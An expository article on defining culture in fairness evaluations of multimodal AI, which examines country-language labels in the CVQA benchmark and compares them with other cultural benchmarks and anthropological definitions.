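# Defining Culture in Fairness Evaluations of Multimodal AI: Country and Language Labels and Lived Cultural Variation

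## What culture means, and why a fairness evaluation has to define it

Fairness evaluation of multimodal AI means testing whether systems that handle both images and text work as well for people of one culture as for people of another. Suppose a model correctly identifies ravioli in one photograph, then gives the same answer for a photograph of manti, the small filled dumplings eaten in Turkey, Armenia and much of Central Asia. One mistake is weak evidence that the model does worse on food from some places than on food from others. To test for that pattern, an evaluator needs many photographs and has to decide which ones belong together.

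The model in this example is a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by starting with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, adding a component that turns a picture into numbers, and training the layers that join the two (Manea and Libovický, 2025, *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*). A text-to-image model instead makes an image from a written description, such as one of Punjabi women outside a mosque in Lahore. A VLM can serve a culture badly by failing to recognise what a picture shows, and a text-to-image model can do so by drawing a place or its people wrongly.

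Evaluators compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks for VLMs use visual question answering (VQA), in which the model receives an image and answers a question about it. *WorldCuisines* (2024) is a VQA benchmark about food, with questions in 30 languages and dialects on the names and origins of dishes. Its images include various stuffed pastas and dumplings, since cooks in many places wrap meat, cheese or vegetables in dough.

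In tests for *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right name for 92.7% of the *WorldCuisines* dishes and the right country for 78.4%, both from multiple-choice lists. The order was reversed on the different images of *World in a Frame* (2025), where GPT-5 got the country right for 87.7% of single food items and the name right for 63.5%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but the reversal still matters because someone has to decide whether knowing a cuisine means naming its dishes or knowing where they come from. The four figures can't be used to answer the question about manti, because each is an average over all the food in the test.

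An earlier benchmark, *Food-500 Cap* (2023), did report results by region. It sorted dishes into seven groups (Chinese, Japanese, Indian, Asian, Western, Latin-American and "worldwide") and found that different models were strong and weak in much the same regions. The suspected cause was the training data, in which Japanese food, for instance, appears far less often than European and American food. This is the sort of pattern the evaluator is looking for, but it is a pattern across those seven groups, and it is not obvious which of them manti belongs in.

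### Scores, gaps and groups

This kind of evaluation mainly uses three quantities. The score for a group g is the share of its items that the model answers correctly, s(g) = c(g) / n(g), where c(g) is the number of correct answers and n(g) is the number of items in the group. The performance gap is the difference between two groups' scores, often the highest minus the lowest. The score of the worst-served group is the smallest s(g).

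A model might be asked 60 food questions about each of Italy, Turkey and Vietnam, and answer 54, 45 and 36 correctly. The group scores would be 90%, 75% and 60%, with a gap of 30 percentage points between the best and worst. Evaluators watch the worst group's score because an average can hide it. If the model learned to answer all 60 Italian questions, its overall score would rise from 75% to about 78%, but the score for Vietnam would stay at 60% and the gap would grow to 40 points.

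Some evaluators instead measure every gap from one reference group. With Italy as the reference, the gap is 15 points for Turkey and 30 for Vietnam. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on text models, found that the reference is usually Western or American culture, or the English language.

All of these numbers depend on what g stands for. Suppose that a third of each country's photographs came from cities, a third from towns and a third from villages, and that within each country the model did equally well on all three, answering 18 out of 20 correctly for Italy, 15 for Turkey and 12 for Vietnam. An evaluator who groups the same 180 answers by type of settlement gets a different result.

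| | Grouped by country | Grouped by settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Group scores | 90%, 75%, 60% | 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Gap, highest minus lowest | 30 points | 0 points |
| Worst-served group | 60% | 75% |
| Overall score | 75% | 75% |

The regrouping leaves the model and its answers unchanged, but it changes every score except the overall one, which contains no information about fairness. The evaluator therefore has to define culture before she can have any fairness results.

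After naming the groups, evaluators still have to decide how to write the questions. Manea and Libovický point out that translating one set of questions into many languages gives directly comparable scores, but the text may be foreign to the people it is meant to represent. Writing separate questions for each culture avoids that risk but loses the direct comparison. Some of the 30-point gap between Italy and Vietnam might come from harder questions about Vietnam. This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

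### Rival definitions of culture

Anthropologists have disagreed about what culture means since their discipline began, and each of the main definitions would lead an evaluator to measure something different.

In *Primitive Culture*, the English anthropologist Tylor (1871) gave the classic definition of culture as "that complex whole" of knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and any other habits that people acquire as members of a society. He wrote of culture in the singular and thought all societies had it in various "grades", with "lower tribes" beneath "higher nations". *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) credits Franz Boas with rejecting such rankings early in the twentieth century and insisting on understanding each culture on its own terms. But even Tylor did not treat a nation and a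 culture as the same thing, since he remarked, in a less well-known passage, that his subject was not the history of tribes or nations but the condition of knowledge, religion, art and custom among them.

An evaluator who followed Tylor would list a society's dishes, holidays, laws and greetings, write a question about each, and count how many the model answers correctly. This is practical because most of the answers can be checked. But the list has no natural end and no weights, so a question about a wedding rite counts as much as one about a snack.

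Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, complained that Tylor's "whole" had come to obscure more than it revealed. As an example, he cited a respected introduction to anthropology in which Clyde Kluckhohn defined culture in eleven different ways over 27 pages, including as a people's total way of life and as a storehouse of pooled learning. Geertz wrote, "It is necessary to choose," and defined culture in terms of meaning. He saw it as "webs of significance" that people have spun themselves and that the student of culture has to interpret.

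His best-known example, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, involves three boys who each contract their right eyelid. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and the third is making fun of the second boy's clumsy wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. A "thin description" covers only that movement. A "thick description" also includes what the boy is doing and the shared code that lets other people understand him. A VLM has the same limitation as the camera, since it has only the photograph and the accompanying words.

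Geertz also describes a case from the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen, who set out with a Berber sheikh to collect compensation under a traditional trade pact. The raiders' tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. French officers, whose government had abolished the pact, could not believe the story, took Cohen for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep. Geertz finds Jewish, Berber and French frames of interpretation in the same events and attributes the outcome to the confusion between them. A photograph of the events labeled "Morocco" would show a man, some riders and a flock, but not the three frames.

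He reached such readings through long fieldwork. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) wants AI developers to learn from thick description. She objects that developers who rely only on better data and "debiasing" treat stereotyped images without asking what they mean to the people involved. Yet she concedes that fieldwork, which takes one to three years of living in a community, is an impractical alternative.

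Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried something much shorter with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote descriptions of scenes from their own surroundings, commented individually on the images that a text-to-image model made from them, and then talked the images over in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. They sorted the participants' judgements into five kinds:

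- Incorrectness is the plainest. There is only one Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka, and a picture of it is right or wrong.
- Missingness is about what never turns up. One Sri Lankan saw no post offices, no railway stations and, for an island, no beaches.
- Specificity is about whether a detail belongs to one's own part of a culture. An Indian participant placed the saris in some images in the north of the country and noted that a Marathi sari looks a little different.
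- Coherence is about whether the parts go together. A picture meant to show the Sinhalese new year had Tamil clothes and lanterns that looked Chinese.
- Connotation is about what an image suggests. Plenty of Pakistani men have beards, but a set of images in which every man had one struck participants as a Western stereotype.

Only incorrectness is easy to score as right or wrong. Participants disagreed on other points. One Pakistani participant defended images of women in traditional dress as true to the culture, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". The study had 37 participants, whom the researchers chose for variety, so it cannot show how common either opinion is. But the participants' comments do show that an accuracy score misses much of what people care about in pictures of themselves.

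Another view holds that culture is something people do with one another. AlKhamissi and colleagues trace it to Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as a performance in which people take on roles and adjust them to suit the people around them. Bucholtz and Hall (2005), in *Identity and interaction*, developed a version for the study of language, known as sociocultural linguistics. They hold that the way people speak and act produces their identity, whereas common sense suggests the reverse. In their account, identity includes broad demographic categories, stances that people adopt for a moment in a conversation, and positions that have meaning only within a local community.

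Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, extend this framework from identity to culture and explain its five principles. Identity forms through interaction (emergence), on several levels at once, from nationality down to a single exchange (positionality). People construct it with signs that point to social meanings (indexicality). An American who asks for a "pop" where others would say "soda" hints at being from the Midwest, and the shared knowledge that Midwesterners say "pop" is itself a piece of culture. Identities take their meaning from their relation to other identities (relationality). Any account of an identity is incomplete because it depends on the situation and on the person giving it (partialness).

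An evaluator who holds this view would put a model into conversations and check whether it adjusts to the speaker and the occasion. An Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops said that the clothes in an image would be right for the village but not for the city, so a question about what that person wears would have no single correct answer. Fairness also becomes harder to calculate, because s(g) requires every item to stay in one group throughout the test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers might find cultural categories in the data instead of fixing them beforehand. That would provide groups again, but not necessarily ones that anyone would recognise as their own, and two evaluators with different data might find different groups.

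Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, prefer a scheme that accommodates several of these views. They take it from the anthropologist Leslie White, who in 1959 located culture within people, as beliefs and concepts; between people, in their interactions; and outside people, in objects such as tools and works of art. Food photographs show the objects but leave out the other two, such as the belief that makes a dish proper for a funeral and the host who presses a second helping on a guest.

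### How benchmark makers frame culture

Few benchmark makers argue for a definition of culture, but their test items imply one. AlKhamissi and colleagues read 20 benchmarks closely and found four framings. Under culture-as-knowledge, culture is a body of facts for the model to recall, as in CulturalBench, a set of questions about many regions that people wrote and checked. Under culture-as-preference, it is a set of shared attitudes. NormAd, for example, tests whether models can judge if everyday behaviour is acceptable by the etiquette of 75 countries. Under culture-as-dynamics, it is meaning that arises in a particular context, and the clearest example is CuLEmo, which tests how well models understand emotions across cultures. Culture-as-bias is concerned with harm, and BBQ, for instance, tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes about social groups.

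The knowledge framing clearly follows Tylor's inventory, and the dynamics framing owes much to Goffman. The preference framing comes from psychologists who compare countries by survey, while AlKhamissi and colleagues added the bias framing to cover a kind of test specific to AI. Most of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on knowledge or preference. Their categories overlap, since they put BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. They also concentrated on text and left out VQA benchmarks such as *WorldCuisines*, although a question that asks for the name of a dish fits the knowledge framing.

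The choice of framing matters for a fairness evaluation because a test of cultural knowledge and a test for demeaning portrayals can both have "culture" in their titles. A developer could train a model to answer questions about Italian and Turkish food equally well, and the model could still write demeaning captions for photographs of Turkish families.

### Demographic and semantic proxies

Because evaluators need something they can record, they use a proxy, such as a country, to stand in for something hard to measure, such as a culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues arrived at the term "proxy" after surveying 90 papers on culture in language models, published between 2020 and 2024, none of which explicitly defined culture. Instead, the datasets defined it implicitly. They call this strategy "wholly sensible" but ask for more openness about which facets of culture a dataset covers.

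They distinguish two kinds of proxy. Demographic proxies identify groups of people by attributes such as country or region, language, religion, ethnicity, age or class. Semantic proxies identify subject matter, such as food and drink, kinship, or emotions and values. Every study uses both. A study of one country's festivals, for example, uses the country as its demographic proxy and festivals as its semantic proxy. In the arithmetic above, the demographic proxy supplies the groups and the semantic proxy supplies the items. A 30-point gap between Italy and Vietnam on food questions is therefore a gap in recognising the two countries' food. An evaluator who reads it as a gap between cultures has to assume that both country and food are good proxies for culture.

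*ExCAM* (2026) instructs annotators, the people who label or judge test items, to treat a text as culture-related if it contains at least one demographic proxy, explicit or implied. Even a question about technology or mathematics can qualify if the demographics are clear. Under this rule, a proxy determines which texts count as cultural, which is a larger role than representing a culture defined by other means.

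Region and language are by far the most common demographic proxies for culture. Of the 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues read, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. Zhou and colleagues found that 36% of the 57 papers they examined used nationality as a proxy. Both counts come from research on language technology, and Adilazuarda and colleagues excluded image models. But *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers that also covers image benchmarks, likewise found that researchers approximate culture mainly through stand-ins such as countries, languages, food and rituals, which it describes as "partial windows". CVQA, a widely used VQA benchmark, labels each question with both a country and a language.

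## The country-language pair in the CVQA benchmark

CVQA contains 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 images, covering 30 countries and 31 languages. Each question's cultural label is a country-language pair, such as Mexico-Spanish. Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) built CVQA as an alternative to earlier VQA benchmarks, most of which were in English. Some of the multilingual ones had translated their questions but kept the same, mostly Western, images. For CVQA, people who knew each place chose the images and wrote the questions in both the local language and English.

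Fairness was part of CVQA's purpose. Romero and colleagues told contributors that the objective was to measure "potential bias in visual AI models". In *Cultural awareness in AI*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where he was a doctoral student, Romero said he hoped the work would encourage others to build models with more knowledge of the world's cultures, which would make AI "fairer for more people".

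CVQA calls culture hard to define and, following Adilazuarda and colleagues, uses common local knowledge as a proxy for it. This is what people in a region generally know about things such as its dishes, history and places. The paper acknowledges that this proxy misses many nuances, that the benchmark's labels go no finer than the country, and that common knowledge may vary by city and age.

### Why the label has two parts

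Romero and colleagues chose country-language pairs because a country or a language alone would merge groups they wanted to keep apart. The label "Spanish" would combine questions from Mexico and Spain, and the label "Indonesia" would combine questions in Indonesian and Javanese.

The language in the pair subdivides the questions from only three countries. India has six pairs (Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu), Indonesia has four and Ethiopia has two. The other 27 countries have one pair each, so the pair groups their questions exactly as a country label would. Three languages have questions from more than one country. Spanish is paired with seven countries, and Chinese and Urdu with two each.

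Even when a country has only one pair, the language label identifies whose questions these are. France appears only as France-Breton, Ireland only as Ireland-Irish and Nigeria only as Nigeria-Igbo. A low score on the Breton questions would be weak evidence about how well a model serves Paris or Marseille. The list also omits Turkey, Armenia and all of Central Asia, so an evaluator with a photograph of manti would have no pair to assign it to. It has no English-language pair either, which Romero and colleagues list as a limitation, so evaluators can't use CVQA to measure gaps from the usual American or English-language reference group.

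Later results give some support for treating the Spanish-speaking countries separately. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) lists CVQA scores for each country-language pair for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, which anyone can download and run. The smaller version has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger has 13 billion.

| Pair | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
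|---|---|---|
| Spain-Spanish | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| Chile-Spanish | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Colombia-Spanish | 56.4% | 61.4% |
| Argentina-Spanish | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| Ecuador-Spanish | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Mexico-Spanish | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Uruguay-Spanish | 43.5% | 39.7% |

The simple average of the seven scores is 54.8% for the smaller model and 56.5% for the larger one. An evaluator with a single label for Spanish would see only this slight improvement, but the pairs let her see that the score for Uruguay fell and that the gap between Spain and Uruguay grew from 23.5 to 30.7 points. Each pair has at least 200 questions, so chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large. Harder questions could, and Romero and colleagues warn that difficulty varies by region. In Chinese, however, the smaller model scored 48.6% for both China and Singapore.

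### How annotators made the questions

Romero and colleagues looked for annotators in their own networks of linguists and language-technology researchers. Annotators had to speak the language fluently and be used to the local culture. The guidelines allowed at most three people per country-language pair, including a leader responsible for finding the others. Anyone who contributed at least 100 validated questions, or managed several of the sets, became a co-author. Most co-authors list a university or research laboratory as their affiliation, so the questions about everyday life in Kenya or Ecuador probably come from people with more education than most Kenyans or Ecuadorians.

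The 76 annotators also received an anonymous questionnaire, and Romero and colleagues had information on 36 of them when they wrote the paper. Of these 36, about 89% had lived in the country in question for more than 16 years, about a third were women, and the largest age group was 18 to 30. Long residence is good evidence that an annotator knows a place, but not that she is typical of the people who live there. The 36 responses are also too few to describe each of the 39 teams. The age profile probably matters most for subjects such as pop culture, where people over 60 might have written quite different questions.

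Each annotator began with an image that showed some aspect of the culture and fitted one of ten categories. Romero and colleagues took most of these from OK-VQA, a general VQA dataset with no particular focus on culture. They kept seven of its categories:

- vehicles and transportation
- cooking and food
- people and everyday life
- sports and recreation
- plants and animals
- objects, materials and clothing
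- brands and products

CVQA split an eighth category, which had covered geography, history, language and culture, into one for geography, buildings and landmarks and another for tradition, art and history, and added a category for public figures and pop culture. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' terms, the resulting ten categories are CVQA's semantic proxies for culture, and the country-language pairs are its demographic proxies. Teams did not have to cover the categories evenly, so one pair's score may depend more on food and another's more on landmarks.

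Romero and colleagues preferred annotators' own photographs, because pictures from the web may already be in a model's training data. Where that was impractical, annotators could use openly licensed images from sites such as Flickr and Wikimedia Commons. Annotators supplied the most photographs of their own for the food category and the fewest for public figures. They had to blur the faces of private individuals and any text that gave away the answer, and avoid images that would perpetuate stereotypes.

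The annotators then wrote one to three questions per image, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Each question had to be impossible to answer without the image. In the guidelines' example about Ecuador's Mama Negra festival, "In which month is this celebration held?" is acceptable, but a question that names the festival is not, because a model could answer it from text alone. Each question also had to make sense without the answer options, so that researchers could use it in open-ended tests too. The annotators translated everything into English by hand.

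Some of the sample items require knowledge that a visitor would be unlikely to have. One Indonesia-Javanese photograph shows a man standing in the middle of a road, and the task is to pick the local term for him, *polisi cepek*, and identify that he is managing the intersection. Other items also count toward their pair's score but have little to do with culture. An Indonesia-Indonesian item involves choosing the year of a photograph from 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2023. Another item, about the colour of a T-shirt worn by the youngest person in a group, would work equally well in any country.

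Finally, a second annotator from the same pair checked each item for grammatical mistakes, questions that were not cultural, questions answerable without the image, and images from the wrong sources. This annotator could edit, comment on or approve the item. The step catches errors, but because teams had at most three members, it cannot show how many other speakers of the language would give the same answer. Small teams may also leave their own habits in the data. Romero and colleagues noticed that the India-Bengali set has many questions beginning with "how", which could reflect either the taste of one or two writers or something about Bengali culture.

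### The label on a sesame sweet

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) shows an item from the India-Marathi set with an image of tilgul, a sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery, an unrefined sugar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the right answer. This would raise the model's score on the 202 India-Marathi questions by about half a percentage point.

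The label on this item contains two facts, that the country is India and that the language is Marathi. It leaves out a good deal that someone who eats tilgul might consider part of the culture:

- **Where in India the sweet comes from.** The label names no state, city or village. Romero and colleagues also stripped the location data from every image file, a sensible precaution for privacy that removes another clue.
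- **Who else makes it.** Speakers of other Indian languages may have the same sweet, or a close relative with another name, but an item can have only one pair.
- **When people eat it and what it means to them.** A sweet for guests and a sweet for a religious festival would get the same label.
- **Whose knowledge the answer represents.** The label doesn't include the age, religion, class or caste of the annotator, or of the people who make the sweet.

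Annotators could put some of this into the question instead. A Philippines-Filipino item about *puto bumbong*, a rice cake, includes a question about when people usually sell it, and the answer is the Christmas season. A model that answers correctly shows some knowledge of the occasion as well as the food. But that answer counts toward the same total as one naming the cake, and the total doesn't show knowledge of occasions separately.

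A finer label would help with the first omission but would not settle the second. *DIWALI* (2025), a text-only dataset of Indian cultural items, labels each item with a region, usually a state. It lists apong, a rice beer, under Assam, but the description says that the Mising tribe brews it, so the label is still broader than the community that makes the drink. *VIRAASAT* (2026), also text-only and about India, ties items to states too, and acknowledges that some span several states or have shared regional variants.

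The language half of the label can also be misleading. One sample item from Malaysia-Malay pairs an image of an altar with a question about which religion its users practise. The correct answer is Taoism. Islam, the religion of most Malay speakers in Malaysia, is one of the wrong options. The item is reasonable as a question about Malaysia, but "Malay" here describes the language of the question rather than the people who pray at the altar.

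In many experiments, the language label doesn't describe the language that the model reads. Zhao and colleagues used only the English translations, to separate recognition of cultural content from skill in a language. They note that this makes the test closer to a measure of visual cultural knowledge than of culture as people practise it through language. When the tilgul item is given in English, "Marathi" indicates only which team of annotators wrote the question.

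### Scores in 2024 and since

Romero and colleagues tested each model in English and in the local languages. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored highest, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was the best open model.

| Model | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% |
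| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 35.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% |

CVQA provides its questions in both English and local languages. This is one of its main strengths, since an evaluator can see how much of a low score comes from the language. When the questions were in local languages instead of English, GPT-4o's score fell by only about one point and Gemini's rose slightly, while LLaVA's fell by 14. On the Mongolian set, LLaVA answered 40% correctly in English but about 28% in Mongolian, hardly better than guessing. On the Brazilian set, it scored about 61% in English and 51% in Portuguese. Trouble reading Mongolian cannot explain the gap of roughly 21 points between the two sets in English.

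Telling the models which country an image came from made little difference. It raised LLaVA's score in English from 48.3% to 49.6% and lowered the score of CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, from 43.8% to 42.7%. One possible reason is that the options for many items all come from the same country. If all four options are Filipino rice cakes, for example, knowing that the image came from the Philippines doesn't help a model choose between them.

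The subject of the question mattered more. LLaVA scored 58.9% in English on people and everyday life, but 45.4% on food and 44.5% on pop culture. Its average also fell from 49.6% to about 30% when Romero and colleagues removed the answer options from the prompt and checked which of the four answers it was most likely to produce.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025 at least one open model had come close to GPT-4o's old result. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on 31 of the 39 pairs, and Meta's Llama3.2-11B scored 69.6%. They also trained a model, CulturalPangea, on millions of questions about cultural subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It scored 59.1%, only 2.2 points above the model they started from. It improved more, by 15 points, on a test of recognising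 particular people, places and things. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a median score of about 60% in English across 25 cultural groups.

More recent results come from small models. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored between about 44% and 50%. Adding multilingual training data made little difference, and the choice of underlying language model mattered more. In Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*, a small language model scored 25.6% without images, no better than guessing, and 45.5% after training on images. The annotators therefore seem to have written questions that need the picture, at least for a model of this size.

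These results are not a good guide to the strongest current models, which are far larger. On *PUMA* (2026), a benchmark of images and documents about Poland, Qwen3.5's mean score rose from 8.8 with 2 billion parameters to 55.5 with 397 billion.

### Units in other multimodal benchmarks

Other benchmark makers have divided the world differently, often for practical reasons. Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) introduced CulturalVQA, which has 2,378 questions about 11 countries, in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*. They state that they use a country as a proxy for a cultural group and assume common ground within each one. For variety, they chose countries from different cultural groupings in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and included more from its African-Islamic group because other datasets tend to neglect that group.

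About 44% of CulturalVQA's questions concern traditions and rituals, compared with 13% of CVQA's, by Awal and colleagues' count. CulturalVQA's questions are open-ended, and each has up to five answers from people in the country concerned, which gives some indication of whether those people agree. The benchmark includes the United States and Canada, and GPT-4o scored 67% and 72% on the North American questions but between 43% and 56% on the African ones. However, all six of CVQA's Indian country-language pairs would fall under one label in CulturalVQA.

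*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the "cultural tradition" in art as its unit. It has 7,410 artworks with expert commentaries, which range from colour and brushwork to symbolism and philosophy. This range suits works such as a Chinese painting of plum blossoms, where a model may recognise the flower but miss its association with resilience. But the eight traditions are an odd assortment. Western, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic art appear beside "Mural", which mainly means Buddhist wall paintings, and "Hermitage", which is the collection of a museum in St Petersburg. The Chinese team wrote the commentaries on murals, and the Western team wrote those on the Hermitage. Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the items, so Yu and colleagues recommend a smaller, balanced version for comparisons between traditions.

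Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture in a Frame* that real photographs make a test too easy because each typically contains only one culture. Their benchmark, C3B, uses comics, many of them AI-generated. It covers 77 cultures, which they show as shaded regions on a world map. A single image can have several correct cultural labels, which is a significant departure from CVQA. However, Song and colleagues also classify any image with two distinct cultures as a "cultural conflict", so the term would apply to a happy wedding between families from different cultures as well as to a quarrel.

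Benchmarks from 2026 still use countries and languages as labels. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether models can choose which of two images matches a country's values, and reports results by country. Averaged over six models, scores ranged from 58.1% for Mexico to 68.8% for the United States. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, 2026) groups 20,911 exam questions by language, covering 18 languages. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long videos, uses locales, the codes that software developers use for a language in a particular country. Its code for Tamil in India, ta-IN, is equivalent to CVQA's India-Tamil label. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) compares models in ten Indian languages, four more than CVQA has.

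| Benchmark | Unit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Country-language pair | India-Marathi, France-Breton |
| CulturalVQA | Country | India, Turkey, Rwanda |
| VULCA-Bench | Artistic tradition | Chinese, Islamic, Hermitage |
| C3B | Culture, sometimes several per image | 77 cultures on a world map |
| *IndicVisionBench* | Language within one country | Bengali, Kannada, Odia |
| *ValueGround* | Country | Mexico, Germany, United States |
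| Kaleidoscope | Language | Portuguese, Nepali |
| *MINERVA-Cultural* | Locale | Tamil in India, English in Britain |
| *PUMA* | One country | Poland |

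## Is a country or a language a fair stand-in for a culture?

Seven of the nine benchmarks in the table above group their items by country, language or both. Researchers who work on text models often do the same, though many have doubts about it. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. They also examined the papers' stated limitations. In 28% of the papers, researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture differences within groups. The most common limitation, reported in 40%, was that the data covered too few cultures. Researchers with a fixed budget can't easily fix both problems, because adding countries leaves less money for subdividing the ones they already have. These counts include only the limitations that researchers chose to report, so coarse proxies are probably more common than 28%.

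Some benchmark makers write as if a nation were a culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite SeaExam, a test about Southeast Asia with statements such as "In Chinese culture...". BLEnD, CDEval, LLM-GLOBE and X-FACTR rely on national groups, which hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. LLM-GLOBE also equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", although many Arabic speakers live elsewhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues find this fault in six of the benchmarks they reviewed. That may be an undercount, because the six don't include NormAd, which tests etiquette country by country.

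One objection to using countries as stand-ins for cultures draws on the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that nation-states are political constructions. Colonial rule, migration and changing economies shaped them, so there is no reason to expect their borders to match those of a culture. This is a good argument against treating nations as natural units, but it doesn't settle whether a country label works. An arbitrary border may still separate two school systems for a century, and only evidence can show whether people on either side now differ.

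### Three premises

An evaluator who reads a gap between Italy and Turkey as a gap between two cultures relies on three premises:

- People under one label share the knowledge or practice that the test asks about.
- People under different labels differ in it.
- The evaluator can give each item and each person the right label.

If people under a country or language label don't share the relevant knowledge, the label's score is an average over groups that the model may serve very differently. A gap between two labels' scores must come from something else, such as harder questions for one label, if the people under them don't differ.

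Wrong labels usually make a gap between cultures look too small. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions about one culture and 60% of those about another, but a fifth of the questions in each set really belong to the other culture. The measured scores would be 84% and 66%, a gap of 18 points instead of 30. In general, if a share m of each set has the wrong label, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2m), so it disappears when half the labels are wrong.

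For most purposes, a country or language label is a good enough stand-in for a culture if two people who share the label are more alike on the subject of the test than two people with different labels, even if the premises are not perfectly true.

How well a country stands in for a culture depends on the subject. *CultureScore* (2026), an evaluation of models that generate video, compared reference articles about the customs of ten countries, including Brazil, Iran and Japan. A language model converted each article into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of countries, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average was 0.558 for articles on family and 0.415 for articles on etiquette. Most of the family articles described respect for elders, extended families and patriarchal households. A country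 label therefore probably separates people better on manners than on family life. But similar wording, and not just similar customs, could raise these figures, and because each article describes a whole country, the comparison can't show whether the people in it are alike.

### Hard cases among CVQA's pairs

CVQA has separate country-language pairs for Urdu in India and Urdu in Pakistan. The partition of British India in 1947 left Urdu speakers on both sides of a new border, and they have since had different schools, currencies and politicians. Separate pairs make sense for questions about these subjects. But spoken Urdu and Hindi are close enough for their speakers to converse, and an Urdu speaker in Delhi uses the same streets and shops as her Hindi-speaking neighbours. She would probably do better on an India-Hindi question about a Delhi snack than on a Pakistan-Urdu question about a Karachi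 snack, though she might have more in common with people in Karachi when it comes to Urdu poetry.

Urdu is Pakistan's national language, but fewer than one in ten Pakistanis speak it as their first language. Many more grow up with Punjabi, Pashto or Sindhi. CVQA's only country-language pair for Pakistan is Pakistan-Urdu, so a photograph of a Sindhi wedding would have to go under that label.

The two Chinese pairs are easier to defend. Schools in Singapore teach mainly in English, and the country's Chinese majority lives alongside large Malay and Indian minorities. A Singaporean annotator might well choose a photograph of laksa, a spicy noodle soup that many people in mainland China have never eaten. But people in Malaysia eat laksa too, so the same photograph could go under Malaysia-Malay. The small LLaVA model's identical scores for China and Singapore are not evidence that the two pairs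 stand for one culture, because the model may have failed on different things in each.

More people take part in Breton culture than speak Breton. Only a small minority of people in Brittany speak the language, and they also speak French. Someone in Rennes who goes to every *fest-noz*, a night of traditional Breton dancing, but speaks only French takes part in the culture without fitting the France-Breton label. Breton speakers also sit French exams, vote for French politicians and shop in French supermarkets. A France-Breton question about any of these would test knowledge that people in Marseille have too.

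Ethiopia has two country-language pairs, one for Amharic and one for Oromo. Speakers of both languages eat injera, a sour flatbread, and many hold a coffee ceremony in which they roast the beans in front of guests. A photograph of the ceremony could belong to either pair, and its label would mainly show which team of annotators chose it. A photograph of Irreecha, the Oromo thanksgiving festival, would be much easier to assign to one pair. A person can also fit both labels, since many Oromo speak Amharic as a second language.

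Evaluators could check many of these cases. For example, they could give the India-Urdu questions to people from the Pakistan-Urdu and India-Hindi teams and see who answered them best. If the Hindi speakers did as well as the Urdu speakers, the two Indian labels would not separate people on those questions. CVQA's quality check doesn't test this, because both annotators came from the same country-language pair.

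### People who fit several labels or none

The Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. A country label divides them into four groups, each a minority within its country, so an evaluator can't tell from four national scores how well a model serves Kurds. A Kurdish language label would group them together, but only roughly. Speakers of its two main varieties, Kurmanji and Sorani, can have trouble understanding each other and usually write in different alphabets. Some Kurds in Turkey mainly speak Turkish. Many Kurds celebrate Newroz, the new year festival, as a national holiday, but Persians and several other peoples celebrate it too, under various spellings.

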